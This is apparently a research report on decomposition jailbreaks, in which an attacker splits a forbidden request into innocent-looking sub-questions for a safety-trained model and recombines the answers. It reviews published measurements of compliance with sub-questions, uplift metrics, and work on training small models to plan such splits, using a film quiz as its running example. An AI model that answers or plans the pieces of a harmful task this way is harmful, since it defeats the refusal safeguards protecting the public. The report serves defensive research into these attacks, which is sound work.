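# Attacker decomposition skill as the limiting factor in decomposition jailbreaks

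## What is a decomposition attack, and what must the attacker be good at?

A decomposition attack is a way of getting a forbidden result out of a guarded AI model by asking it several harmless-looking questions and combining the answers. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests that would help someone do serious harm. Most research on getting around that training is about jailbreaks, prompts that push a model into answering a request it should refuse. A decomposition attack instead sends the model only pieces of the forbidden request, each of which looks like something an ordinary user might ask.

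*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) and *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the attack the form that later experiments use. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported finding it in the prompt logs of working criminals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, the criminals' existing skill largely determined what they got from the AI tools. It is harder to establish whether skill matters as much in decomposition attacks generally, because an attack can fail at several points.

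### Why a guarded model answers the parts

Refusal training teaches a model to either answer a request fully or decline it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes this as a yes-or-no judgment about the safety of the prompt, and shows that the result can depend heavily on phrasing. OpenAI's o3, a model with this kind of training, gave a full technical answer to one question about igniting fireworks from a distance but refused another that asked for exactly the same information in more suspicious words. Such requests are dual-use, meaning the same answer could help a display organiser or someone who intends harm, and the prompt alone doesn't show which of them is asking. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that holds a task roughly fixed while varying the intent behind it, is based on the same criticism of comply-or-refuse testing.

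With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a successor method, safe-completions. The company's public summary, OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, presents the change as a shift of attention from the user's input to the model's output. Training now rewards each reply by

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ scores helpfulness and $s$ scores safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that plainly breaks the safety policy earns nothing, however helpful it is. Yuan and colleagues found that this made models safer on dual-use prompts. But both scores depend on a prompt and the final reply to it. The formula has no term for what the same person asked an hour ago in another conversation, or for what that person has already written down. A harmless reply to a harmless question can earn full marks even when it is the last missing piece of something else.

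Glukhov and colleagues distinguish between security and inferential adversaries. A security adversary succeeds when the model produces an output from a forbidden set, which anyone can check by reading one reply. An inferential adversary succeeds by learning something from whichever replies help, so it may get the answer even from a model that never produces a forbidden output.

Guarded models are much more willing to answer the parts of a harmful request than the whole. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measured compliance rates, the share of requests a model answers instead of refusing, on biosecurity questions selected because safety-trained models refuse them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 3% of the questions when the researchers asked them directly, and 42% of the sub-questions that a small attacker model derived from them. GPT-5 answered about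 1% and 48%, respectively. Both models still left more than half of the sub-questions unanswered.

### Three roles and a quiz question

The attack has three roles. The decomposer splits the task into sub-questions, the target (a capable, safety-trained model) answers them, and the composer combines the answers into a final result. In most experiments, a single attacker model that is weaker than the target and willing to help with anything acts as both decomposer and composer, though a person could do either job. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a benign example in which someone building a robot asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. None of these questions paraphrases another, but the answers all contribute to the same project.

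Glukhov and colleagues' version of the attack runs in rounds. In each round, the decomposer writes a handful of self-contained sub-questions and the target answers them. The attacker model extracts the part of each answer that bears on the original task and adds it to a running record, which the next round's questions can build on. After the last round, the composer uses the record to answer the original question.

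Suppose a film quiz has an assistant that will discuss anything about cinema except the prize question: "Which film won Best Picture in the year this director was born?" The director on the card is Steven Spielberg, and "year" means the year of the ceremony. A player who doesn't know the answer tries to get it by asking the assistant smaller questions.

A good split needs two questions. In what year was Steven Spielberg born? The assistant answers 1946. Which film won Best Picture at the ceremony held in 1946? *The Lost Weekend*. The player couldn't have written the second question without the reply to the first, which is why the rounds matter. (Least-to-most prompting, a technique for ordinary hard questions, relies on the same ordering.)

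Now suppose the player asks for Spielberg's birth year and for an alphabetical list of every Best Picture winner. The assistant answers both accurately, but the player can't tell which of the more than ninety titles matches the year, because the split left out the winners' dates.

Another player gets the birth year and then asks which film took the top Oscar in the year Spielberg was born. This is the prize question reworded, so the assistant refuses.

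A third player asks for the birth year and for a table of the 1940s winners, with the release year and the ceremony year of each. The questions and replies are correct and provide everything the player needs, but the player looks up 1946 in the release-year column instead of the ceremony-year column. The player therefore writes *The Best Years of Our Lives*, which came out in 1946 but won at the 1947 ceremony.

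So the attacker has to meet three demands:

- Coverage: the sub-answers, together with whatever the composer already knows, must contain everything that the result requires.
- Innocuous sub-questions: each one must be something the target will answer.
- Correct synthesis: the composer must put the sub-answers together properly.

Researchers who build tests for these attacks have arrived at similar requirements. Brown and colleagues write that success depends on the quality of the sub-questions, including how coarse they are and how fully they cover the task. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, built a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through software tools. They required each task to need several dependent steps, and each step to look benign on its own. To check that the steps looked benign, they showed each one, without its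 context, to three safety filters, which passed about 97% of the steps on average. They also note that a step can be neutral in outline but become refusable once the concrete details are added, so a decomposer can't judge from the plan alone whether a step will seem harmless.

These demands conflict. Asking the whole question is the surest way to cover everything, but the target won't answer it. Smaller pieces look more innocent, but the composer then has more answers to combine. A knowledgeable composer can also compensate for a bad split. For example, a player who already remembered the dates of the Oscar winners could have managed with the alphabetical list. A successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the question was split well.

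### Why the attacker has to be bounded

A player who already knows when Spielberg was born and that *The Lost Weekend* won Best Picture in 1946 doesn't need the assistant. Experiments on decomposition attacks are only meaningful if they account for this. Jones and colleagues model the adversary as a function that takes the available models, the transcript so far and a test for success, then picks the next model and prompt. The adversary wins if any output passes the test within a fixed number of rounds. If nothing limits the adversary, it can write the forbidden output itself and have any model copy it. This would count as misuse even though the model contributed nothing.

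Jones and colleagues therefore require a bounded adversary, and they see two settings where the bound arises naturally. One is automation, where a human must fix a single strategy in advance and can't step in to solve each case. The other is superhuman capability, where the task is beyond any human working alone. Brown and colleagues point out that the bound could also be on speed or tools. For example, an attacker with a private copy of the same model still gains if the company's version runs a hundred times faster.

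The division of labour follows from the bound. In the scheme of Jones and colleagues, the attacker gives the hard but benign parts of a task to the capable model that refuses malicious requests, and the easy but malicious parts to the weak model that doesn't. This is less restrictive than the quiz, where every piece was harmless and only the whole was off limits. An attacker with a weak model that doesn't refuse can leave an objectionable step out of the questions to the capable model and use the weak model for it, provided the step is easy enough.

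To measure what the target contributes, Brown and colleagues define uplift on a set of tasks $T$ as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T)$$

Here $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the attack success rate, the share of tasks that the attack completes, and $r_{\text{weak}}$ is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. If a player gets 20 out of 100 prize questions unaided and 65 with the assistant's help, the uplift is 45 percentage points. A film historian who gets 90 unaided can't gain more than 10 points, however skillfully they question the assistant. So attack success and uplift can move in opposite directions as the attacker improves.

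The choice of tasks therefore matters. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that weak models get wrong, safety-trained models refuse, and strong models that don't refuse can answer. This left 50 biology questions out of 4,800 candidates. Kothamasu and colleagues likewise require the whole task to be too hard for a weak, unguarded model.

Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) use a stricter baseline in *Divide, Consult, Conquer*. For each of their cybersecurity tasks, the target must be able to do the task but refuse it under an added safety instruction, and the attacker model must fail alone even with all the supporting software it will have during the attack. Because the attacker model completes none of these tasks alone, the uplift is the share it completes when it can consult the target. The baseline includes the supporting software because such support can raise scores without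 the target's help. On a separate set of biological tasks, which a model graded out of 100, the attacker model averaged 62.3 when asked directly. Giving it instructions for decomposing the task and access to the grading criteria raised this to 75.3 before the target had answered anything. The target's replies raised it to 83.1. More than half of the apparent uplift over the bare model therefore came from the instructions and grading criteria.

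Success rates are also coarse, since they ignore an attacker who becomes more confident without quite reaching the answer. For multiple-choice questions Glukhov and colleagues compare the probability that the attacker model gives to the correct answer before and after the attack:

$$\text{leakage} = p_{\text{after}} \log \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

The factor in front gives less weight to rises that end at a low value. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the second leaves the attacker about as ignorant as before. With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

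### The claim and its rivals

This report tests the claim that the attacker's planning limits what the attack can achieve, because the target already has the knowledge a task needs. The argument is that researchers choose tasks a strong model could do if it were willing, so when an attack fails, the target had the knowledge but the questions didn't draw it out. Russinovich and colleagues come close to this view when they conclude that decomposition, tracking progress, checking intermediate results and integrating the replies constrain how much of the target's capability becomes a finished solution. But their list includes combining the replies as well as splitting the task, and the claim is only about splitting.

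The argument leaves room for three other explanations.

The target's refusals may be the attack's limiting factor, because even a complete and sensible set of sub-questions fails if the target declines to answer them. Liao and colleagues tested eight targets on 600 harmful goals, with the same attacker model as decomposer and composer throughout. DeepSeek's chat model flatly refused about 11% of the sub-questions, the highest rate among the eight, and its answers led to comparatively less harmful results.

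The target's ability may also limit the attack. In the same experiment, within the Qwen and Gemma model families, judges tended to find the combined result more useful for the harmful goal when a larger model had supplied the sub-answers. The planner was the same throughout, so planning can't explain the difference. The evidence that the target "already holds the knowledge" is also weaker in some studies than in others. Russinovich and colleagues checked this on the target itself in their cybersecurity tests. Brown and colleagues checked that a panel of other strong models agreed on the answer, which makes it likely but not certain that a given target could answer too.

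Finally there is the composer's ability, which undid the player with the table of Oscar winners.

Liao and colleagues also prove a theorem that helps to sort these candidates out, although they derive it for a different purpose. Let $R_n$ be the probability that the composer ends up with a forbidden result when a target of size $n$ answers $k$ sub-questions. Let $R^*$ be the same probability when the answers come from the ideal distribution that the target's training approximates. Then, in the simplest case,

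$$|R_n - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta_n/2}$$

where $\Delta_n$ (unrelated to the uplift above) is the target's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers still are from the ideal ones. As the target improves, success settles towards $R^*$, and what remains in $R^*$ is the training data, the choice of questions and the composer. That is roughly the ceiling the claim describes, except that the composer shares in it. The bound is loose, though. With five sub-questions it exceeds 1, and so rules out nothing, once the excess loss per reply passes 0.4. It supports the claim as a statement about very good targets and is silent on how close present ones come.

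Every step of the attack is necessary, but a factor is limiting only when improving it raises success and improving the others without it changes little. If a player never asks for the dates, a more knowledgeable or more willing assistant makes no difference, but one better question does. Better planning won't help, though, if the assistant refuses to discuss Oscar winners at all. The limiting factor therefore depends on the combination of attacker, target and task, and it can change when any of them does.

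The natural way to test the claim is to vary one role and hold the others fixed, as Liao and colleagues did for the target. This is harder for the decomposer, because a stronger attacker model usually writes better sub-questions, combines the answers better and solves more of the tasks unaided. If the claim is right, attack success should rise after such a swap, but a better composer would also raise it. These explanations can be separated only by replacing the decomposer while keeping the same composer and target.

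## What did research on ordinary question decomposition find?

Researchers were splitting questions for language models before anyone attacked a model that way. In 2022 they wanted correct answers to hard but permitted questions from models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which often failed at multi-step problems. The usual remedy was chain-of-thought prompting, where the prompt includes worked examples with the reasoning written out and the model then writes out its own reasoning before it answers. Three methods from that year went further and had a model write explicit sub-questions. These methods are now outdated because reasoning models work through intermediate steps without special prompts, but they're still a good source on how much a good split helps when the asker isn't hiding the goal.

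### Solving the parts in order

Least-to-most prompting takes its name from educational psychology, where it means helping a student learn a skill through a progressive series of prompts. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to language models in two stages, neither of which involves retraining:

1. The model reads a few examples of problems broken into easier subproblems, followed by a new problem, and lists subproblems for the new one.
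2. The model reads a few examples of solved subproblems and answers the first item on its list. The next prompt contains that item and its answer, followed by the second item, and so on down the list. The last item is the original problem.

The method's best-known result is on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates short English commands into sequences of actions, so that "run left and walk" becomes TURN_LEFT RUN WALK. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli et al., 2022) works through a longer command, "look around right thrice and walk twice". The first stage breaks it into "look right", then "look around right", then "look around right thrice", and separately "walk twice". The model translates "look right" as TURN_RIGHT LOOK. It repeats that four times for "look around right", then repeats the result three times for "look around right thrice".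 Adding WALK WALK gives the full sequence of 26 actions, with no step harder than copying and repeating.

Zhou's team used a version of the test in which the commands require longer action sequences than the training examples do. The GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 translated 99.7% of the commands correctly with least-to-most prompting and 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting. Both prompts contained the same examples of translated commands, but only the least-to-most prompt had a decomposition stage. So the model could already translate the pieces, and splitting the commands helped it use that ability. One would expect the same pattern in attacks if planning were the limiting factor.

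SCAN is unusually easy to split, though. Drozdov and colleagues point out that it has a vocabulary of about 20 words and a grammar of 20 rules, so breaking up a command is much like breaking up a sum. Ordinary sentences are harder, partly because the meaning of a piece can depend on the rest. In SCAN, "walk twice" always becomes WALK WALK, but in a benchmark of questions translated into database queries, the same phrase about an art director needed different translations in different questions. Drozdov and colleagues had the model work through a series of increasingly complete sentences, so that each piece kept enough of its context, and reached 95% accuracy on that benchmark.

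The gains were also much smaller on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, where least-to-most prompting solved 62.4% and chain-of-thought prompting 60.9%. Least-to-most prompting had a larger advantage on problems that take five or more steps (45.2% against 39.1%), and was slightly less accurate on two-step problems. But when Zhou and colleagues wrote decompositions by hand for the problems it had failed, the model could solve almost all of them.

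That finding is probably the strongest support in this literature for the view that planning is the bottleneck. It should be discounted somewhat because, as the researchers note, a person who can correctly decompose a maths problem has nearly solved it, which leaves the model mostly arithmetic. This concern doesn't apply to factual questions, since anyone can see that the film quiz requires a birth year and a list of winners without knowing either of them. The researchers also found that decomposition skill transfers poorly. A prompt that taught the model to decompose maths problems didn't teach it to decompose questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

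Another of their tests suggests that the composer was the weaker step. The model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". It split the lists perfectly, but with twelve words it got only 74% of the answers right (chain-of-thought prompting got 32%). Very few errors involved a wrong last letter, and in most the model dropped or duplicated a letter while joining them, for example by adding "w" to "dte" and getting "dte". Combining also accounted for seven of the thirteen failures on SCAN, where the model treated "after" as "and" and so put the actions in the wrong order. Better splitting would have fixed few of the remaining errors in either test.

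### Knowing the parts and missing the whole

Press, Zhang and colleagues introduced self-ask in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, uses the answer to write the next question, and then answers the original. The survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) distinguishes self-ask from least-to-most prompting by the number of calls to the model, because self-ask splits and solves the question in one pass. Press, Zhang and colleagues also introduced the test set Bamboogle, which *Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes as 125 handwritten questions, each of which merges two questions into one.

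Press's team also introduced a measurement that researchers still use. They asked a model each half of a two-step question separately, then the whole question. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that the model gets wrong as a whole, out of those where it gets both halves right:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{N(\text{both parts right, whole wrong})}{N(\text{both parts right})}$$

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) ran a small test with 20 chains such as Eiffel Tower, France, Paris, where the full question asks for the capital of the country that contains the tower. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answered both halves of all 20 chains correctly but only 12 of the full questions, a gap of 40%. With a second phrasing of the full questions, it got 14 right, a gap of 30%. A typical mistake for small models on this test was to stop halfway, such as answering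 "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

The measure excludes questions where the model lacks one of the facts, because it is meant to isolate failures to combine facts the model knows. If the model had known both facts in only 15 chains and answered 9 of those 15 full questions, the gap would still be 40%.

The original experiments used the GPT-3 family, in which larger models didn't close the gap. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites them as evidence that scale alone doesn't solve the problem. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the measurement on newer models and more varied tasks, including translating a word's opposite into Spanish and giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap shrank as models grew, but by less and less. In the Llama 3 family it fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405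 billion, but it was no smaller in the instruction-tuned 405-billion model than in the 70-billion model. In the OLMo 2 family it fell from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion.

Reasoning models also had smaller gaps. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek, the gap was 41% without reasoning (V3) and 31% with it (R1). The two OpenAI models may differ in other ways, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement between them came from reasoning.

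More recent tests suggest that whether a model can write out intermediate steps now matters more than its size. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, published in January 2026, used chained questions such as who won a Nobel prize in the year equal to 1900 plus an element's atomic number. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single steps and more than 95% of the chained questions of each length, so its gap on two-step questions was about 5% or less. Models that had to answer immediately did much worse. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and GPT-4 answered 9.7%.

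In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in large open models with reasoning switched off. They tested each model only on questions whose individual facts it knew. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory, a gap of 36–63%, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps.

*Composition Collapse* (2026) objects that the measure does not separate failures to combine facts from unreliable recall, so some of this gap may come from recall. Suppose a model recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, and always combines them correctly when it recalls both. Even after answering both single questions correctly, it will fail to recall at least one fact on 19% of the combined questions (1 − 0.9²), and the measure will count those as failures of composition. Testing each fact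 several times would help to separate recall failures from composition failures.

The gap has closed more clearly on simple chains of facts than on less orderly material. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes took the right number of steps through retrieved documents but still linked the evidence incorrectly. In a multilingual test, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found failure rates of up to 18% on two-step questions even though the models had answered both sub-questions correctly.

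### Giving the parts to different solvers

The methods so far use one model for everything. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) divides the work between a decomposer and a set of solvers. The decomposer writes a short program whose steps are sub-questions, each assigned to a named solver. A solver can be a language model with its own prompt and examples, a search engine, a calculator, or another decomposer that breaks the step down further. A controller sends each sub-question to its solver and returns the answer to the decomposer, which then writes the next sub-question.

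To join the first letters of the words in "Jack Ryan", for instance, the decomposer uses one solver to list the words, another to find the first letter of each, and a third to join the letters with a space. The researchers compare this to a program calling functions from a software library. If the solver that finds letters keeps making mistakes, someone can test and replace it without changing the rest. The solvers also don't need to be given the original task, whereas least-to-most prompting always ends with it.

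Decomposition kept accuracy close to 100% on letter-joining tasks as the lists grew, while chain-of-thought accuracy fell. It also made weak models more useful. An older GPT-3 model could reverse long lists almost as well as its successor when the decomposer kept halving the lists until they were short enough to handle. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, a system that used the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XXL as the solver in some cases scored about as well as one built entirely on the much larger Codex.

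Khot and colleagues used a GPT-3-sized model as the decomposer in their search experiments, even when the solvers were small, because only models of that size reliably wrote the structured output the system needed. A decomposition attack usually reverses this arrangement, with a weaker model planning and a more capable one answering. The formatting problem with small decomposers doesn't show that small models plan badly.

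Their maths experiments also show how much the last step, extracting the final answer, can matter. A script that searched the model's reasoning for a fixed phrase missed answers worded differently. Replacing the script with a language model raised accuracy from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K and from 78% to 95% on an easier set, with no change to how the problem was split.

Another experiment comes closer to the attacker's situation, because its solver couldn't see the original question while answering the sub-questions. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) wanted a model's written reasoning to reflect how it reached its answer. They worried that a model might pick up a hint in the question, such as which answer the user seemed to prefer, and write reasoning to justify that answer. So in their method, factored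 decomposition, the model answers each sub-question in a fresh conversation that contains nothing else. It then sees the original question again, along with the sub-answers, and gives a final answer.

On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, a model using factored decomposition answered 81.8% correctly. The same model answered 85.6% correctly when it wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single conversation, with the original question in view, and 86.0% with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Hiding the question from the solver therefore lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

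### What changes when the decomposer is an attacker

Glukhov and colleagues write that their attacker resembles a problem-solving agent and cite the work on decomposed prompting. Their attack uses the same basic technique, including worked examples in the attacker model's prompts.

A good split has much the same requirements in both settings. The sub-questions have to cover the task, make sense on their own when the solver sees nothing else, and come in a workable order when one depends on another's answer. Order matters less for some tasks. Wu and colleagues saw no gain on their maths and question-answering sets from writing sub-questions one at a time instead of all at once. To find out which of two footballers is older, for example, one can ask for their ages in either order, but the questions in the film quiz have to be asked in sequence.

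The roles are arranged quite differently, however.

| Method | Decomposer | Solver | Does the solver see the full question? | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-to-most prompting | One model | The same model | Yes, as the last subproblem | The same model |
| Self-ask | One model | The same model | Yes, throughout | The same model |
| Decomposed prompting | A large model | Separate models or tools | Not necessarily | Usually the last solver |
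| Factored decomposition | One model | The same model, in fresh conversations | No | The same model |
| Decomposition attack of Glukhov and colleagues | A small attacker model | A larger target | No | The small attacker model |

**The attacker has to hide the purpose.** An ordinary decomposer can use whichever split is clearest, but an attacker must use one whose parts the target will answer. None of the experiments above penalised a sub-question for looking suspicious, so they measure only part of the skill an attacker needs. In particular, the result on handwritten maths decompositions shows that a model can usually solve a problem once it has the right split, but it gives no reason to think that a harmful task has a right split consisting only of innocent-looking questions.

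GPT-5 complied with about 48% of Brown and colleagues' sub-questions, which gives a rough sense of how much this restriction could reduce an attacker's success. If a task depended on three particular sub-answers, and the target answered each with that probability independently, an attacker would get all three only 11% of the time. The real rate could differ, because refusals on related questions probably aren't independent and a different set of sub-questions might work equally well. Still, success rates from ordinary decomposition, where nothing gets refused, probably overestimate how often attacks would succeed. They also can't be used to determine whether planning is the limiting factor, because a better planner might find a more innocuous set of sub-questions, or no such set might exist.

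**The attacker can't show the target the full question.** This matters most for least-to-most prompting, which gives the solver the original problem in its last step. Its 99.7% on SCAN therefore depends partly on the solver combining the pieces, which an attacker would have to do elsewhere. The four-point loss from factored decomposition is more relevant and suggests that a solver usually doesn't need the full question.

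But that small loss depended on good sub-questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same capable model in every role and gave it carefully prepared examples, which they had to revise during development because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that didn't make sense alone. In the film quiz, the assistant can't know which kind of year is meant unless the player says so. When the solver can't see the full question, the decomposer has to notice which parts of the context matter and include them. An attacker also has to do this without revealing the purpose, so experiments on ordinary questions probably understate how much the decomposer's skill matters.

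**The attacker's composer may be much weaker than the target.** In Glukhov and colleagues' experiments, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters split questions for a larger target and combined its answers. In most of the ordinary methods, the same model answered the parts and combined the answers, so their results can't show what happens when a weak composer combines a strong solver's answers. The errors in joining letters are a reason to expect some loss.

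However, a large compositionality gap in the attacker model may not make it a bad composer. The gap concerns facts a model has to recall, whereas a composer reads the sub-answers in its prompt. Detkov and colleagues tested this case by putting the facts in the prompt, replacing real names with invented ones so that memory couldn't help, and mixing in 16 irrelevant chains. The models that had correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions from memory now answered all of them correctly, and at least 94% of three-step questions, still without reasoning. At six steps, Kimi answered only 29% correctly and the other two models did no better than chance.

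So for short factual chains, the composer probably isn't what limits an attack. That conclusion doesn't extend to longer tasks, and those three models are far larger than the attacker models in most experiments. Real sub-answers are also longer and messier than one-line facts. However, an attacker can let the composer reason before it answers, which these tests didn't allow.

The shrinking gap also changes how finely an attacker needs to split a task. In 2022, if a solver could answer single steps but not chains of them, someone had to separate every step. A current reasoning model can handle several steps in one question. If the card in the film quiz named *Jaws* instead of its director, the player could ask when the director of *Jaws* was born without first asking who directed it. An attacker may therefore need to plan less when the target is more capable, as long as the target doesn't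 refuse the larger pieces.

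## Can a small model learn to decompose as well as a large one?

Small models seem able to learn to decompose short factual questions and maths problems as well as large ones. Since 2023, several groups have trained models with 7 to 13 billion parameters to write sub-questions, which helped a solver about as much as sub-questions from a far larger model without such training. This matters for attacks because the attacker model is usually small. If small models can learn to plan, planning will limit attackers only until someone trains one to do it; otherwise, it will limit them for as long as they depend on small models.

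### Swapping the decomposer and the solver separately

Wu and colleagues split the work into two stages. A decomposer reads a question and writes up to three sub-questions without answering anything. A solver then receives the question and the sub-questions, answers the sub-questions in order, and gives a final answer, so it also acts as the composer. The researchers could replace either model without changing the other.

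Their large model was GPT-3.5 and their small one was Vicuna-13B, an open-weight model with 13 billion parameters. They tested the pairs on GSM8K, Bamboogle, and DROP, whose questions require counting or arithmetic over a passage of text. DROP scores measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, while GSM8K and Bamboogle scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Decomposer | Solver | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
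|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna-13B | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna-13B, distilled | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B | 28.1 | 21.3 | 32.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna-13B, distilled | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Using the small model, Vicuna, as the decomposer lowered scores by 2 to 9 points, while using it as the solver lowered them by 22 to 37. Distillation, or training Vicuna on GPT-3.5's outputs, helped the decomposer more than the solver. The distilled decomposer recovered all of the loss on GSM8K, nearly all on DROP and a little over half on Bamboogle. The distilled solver recovered about half the loss on GSM8K and got worse on the other two. When the researchers trained the decomposer only on sub-questions that had led to a correct answer, it beat GPT-3.5 on GSM8K (67.8) and DROP (58.0).

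One DROP question asks how many field goals two football teams kicked in the first half. Before distillation, Vicuna generated subquestions about which teams had played and who was ahead at the end. After distillation, it generated subquestions about how many field goals each team had kicked in the first half, much as GPT-3.5 did.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that decomposition needs less stored knowledge than solving. Anyone can split "When was the longest bridge in the world opened?" into a question about which bridge is longest and a question about when it opened. Answering those questions takes facts, and a few thousand training examples can't teach a small model enough of them. They also suggest that decomposition is hard to acquire but easy to copy, just as a physics theorem is easier to learn in class than to discover.

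This is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the contrast. Some of the distilled solvers' errors came from confusion about the task, because they gave the answer to a sub-question as the final answer. Bamboogle is also so small that the gap between 54.4 and 48.8 is only seven questions. On the same test, GPT-3.5 scored 56.8 with sub-questions from Mistral-7B, another small model, which had not been trained to decompose questions. That was slightly more than GPT-3.5 scored with its own sub-questions, so a small model may have had little decomposition skill to learn on that test.

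There is also only limited evidence that the skill carries over to new kinds of question. A decomposer trained on DROP led to a score of 63.2 on GSM8K, just 0.3 points above untrained Vicuna's 62.9. GPT-3.5 scored 65.1 with its own sub-questions. A decomposer trained on GSM8K scored 51.1 on DROP, about halfway between untrained Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

Training also made the distilled decomposer a much worse solver. It scored 6.0 on GSM8K, while the untrained model scored 28.4 with the same sub-questions. In most attack experiments, one model both splits the task and combines the answers, so this kind of training could improve the splitting but damage the combining.

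### Learning from the solver's results

A year earlier, *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning* (Juneja, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) had introduced DaSLaM, a system whose decomposer was trained on feedback from the solver. The solver first attempts the whole problem. The decomposer, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, reads the problem and the attempt, then writes sub-questions. The solver answers these and tries the original problem again.

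The decomposer learned first from example sub-questions and then through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. The score depended partly on whether the solver reached the right answer. The method treats the solver as a black box, using only its text output.

The main solver was text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, it got 41.6% right with chain-of-thought prompting and 45.4% when it was also prompted to write sub-questions. With sub-questions from the trained 13-billion-parameter decomposer, it got 54.5%. Hiding the solver's first attempt from the decomposer lowered this only to 53.2%, so nearly all the gain on AQuA came from training. Geometry was an exception, where the larger model's own sub-questions worked slightly better (22.0% against 21.4%).

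The decomposer had been trained on AQuA's training questions, though, and the larger model hadn't. The result shows that training can make up for a large difference in size, but a large model with the same training might have done better still.

Those models are long obsolete, but *SEARCH-R* (Fu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with newer ones. It used questions that require several facts from different documents, such as which actress is married on screen, in *Grown Ups*, to the man who produced *Here Comes the Boom*. Its decomposer, based on Llama-3.1-8B, splits this into two questions, who produced *Here Comes the Boom* and who plays this producer's wife in *Grown Ups*. The system finds that the producer is Kevin James, puts his name into the second question and gets the answer, Maria Bello.

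With GPT-4o answering, the trained 8-billion-parameter decomposer scored 58.7 on the MuSiQue benchmark, and GPT-4o prompted to decompose scored 58.3. The first stage of training used only 300 examples, and the whole process took a few hours. With Llama-3.1-8B answering, training the decomposer to copy good examples raised the score only from 35.2 to 37.0, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 43.6. Using more examples without reinforcement learning gave 37.7. So the decomposer seems to have learned mainly from which splits led to correct answers, whereas Vicuna had improved just by imitating GPT-3.5.

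Both systems still got their first examples from a larger model. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes A²D, a method that trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to decompose problems entirely by reinforcement learning, without such examples. The model is rewarded for a set of sub-questions if a solver that reads them gets the problem right in at least one of several attempts. Across four sets of maths problems, the average share solved within several attempts rose from 34.2% with the untrained decomposer to 38.2% with the trained one. The researchers then used the sub-questions to help train a separate reasoning model, which averaged 26.5% on eight test sets, compared with 23.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The same decomposer also helped in training Llama models. A small model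 can apparently improve at decomposition without copying a larger one, although the four-point gain was modest.

Chen and colleagues also describe decomposing problems and solving them as different abilities, because adding sub-questions to a model's training examples didn't make it better at solving problems.

However, A²D's sub-questions would be of little use in an attack. For a problem about how many students belong to two school clubs, one sub-question is how to manipulate the given information to apply set theory. That's a reasonable hint for a solver that has the problem, but a target that hasn't been given the problem would have no information to manipulate. When the researchers removed the reward for correct formatting and rewarded success on a single attempt, the decomposer worked out the answer itself and passed it on. Training a model to help a solver doesn't automatically teach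 it to write self-contained questions.

### Small models in charge of large ones

Other researchers have trained small models to coordinate larger ones. This job is broader than splitting a question, because the coordinator also chooses which model or tool handles each piece.

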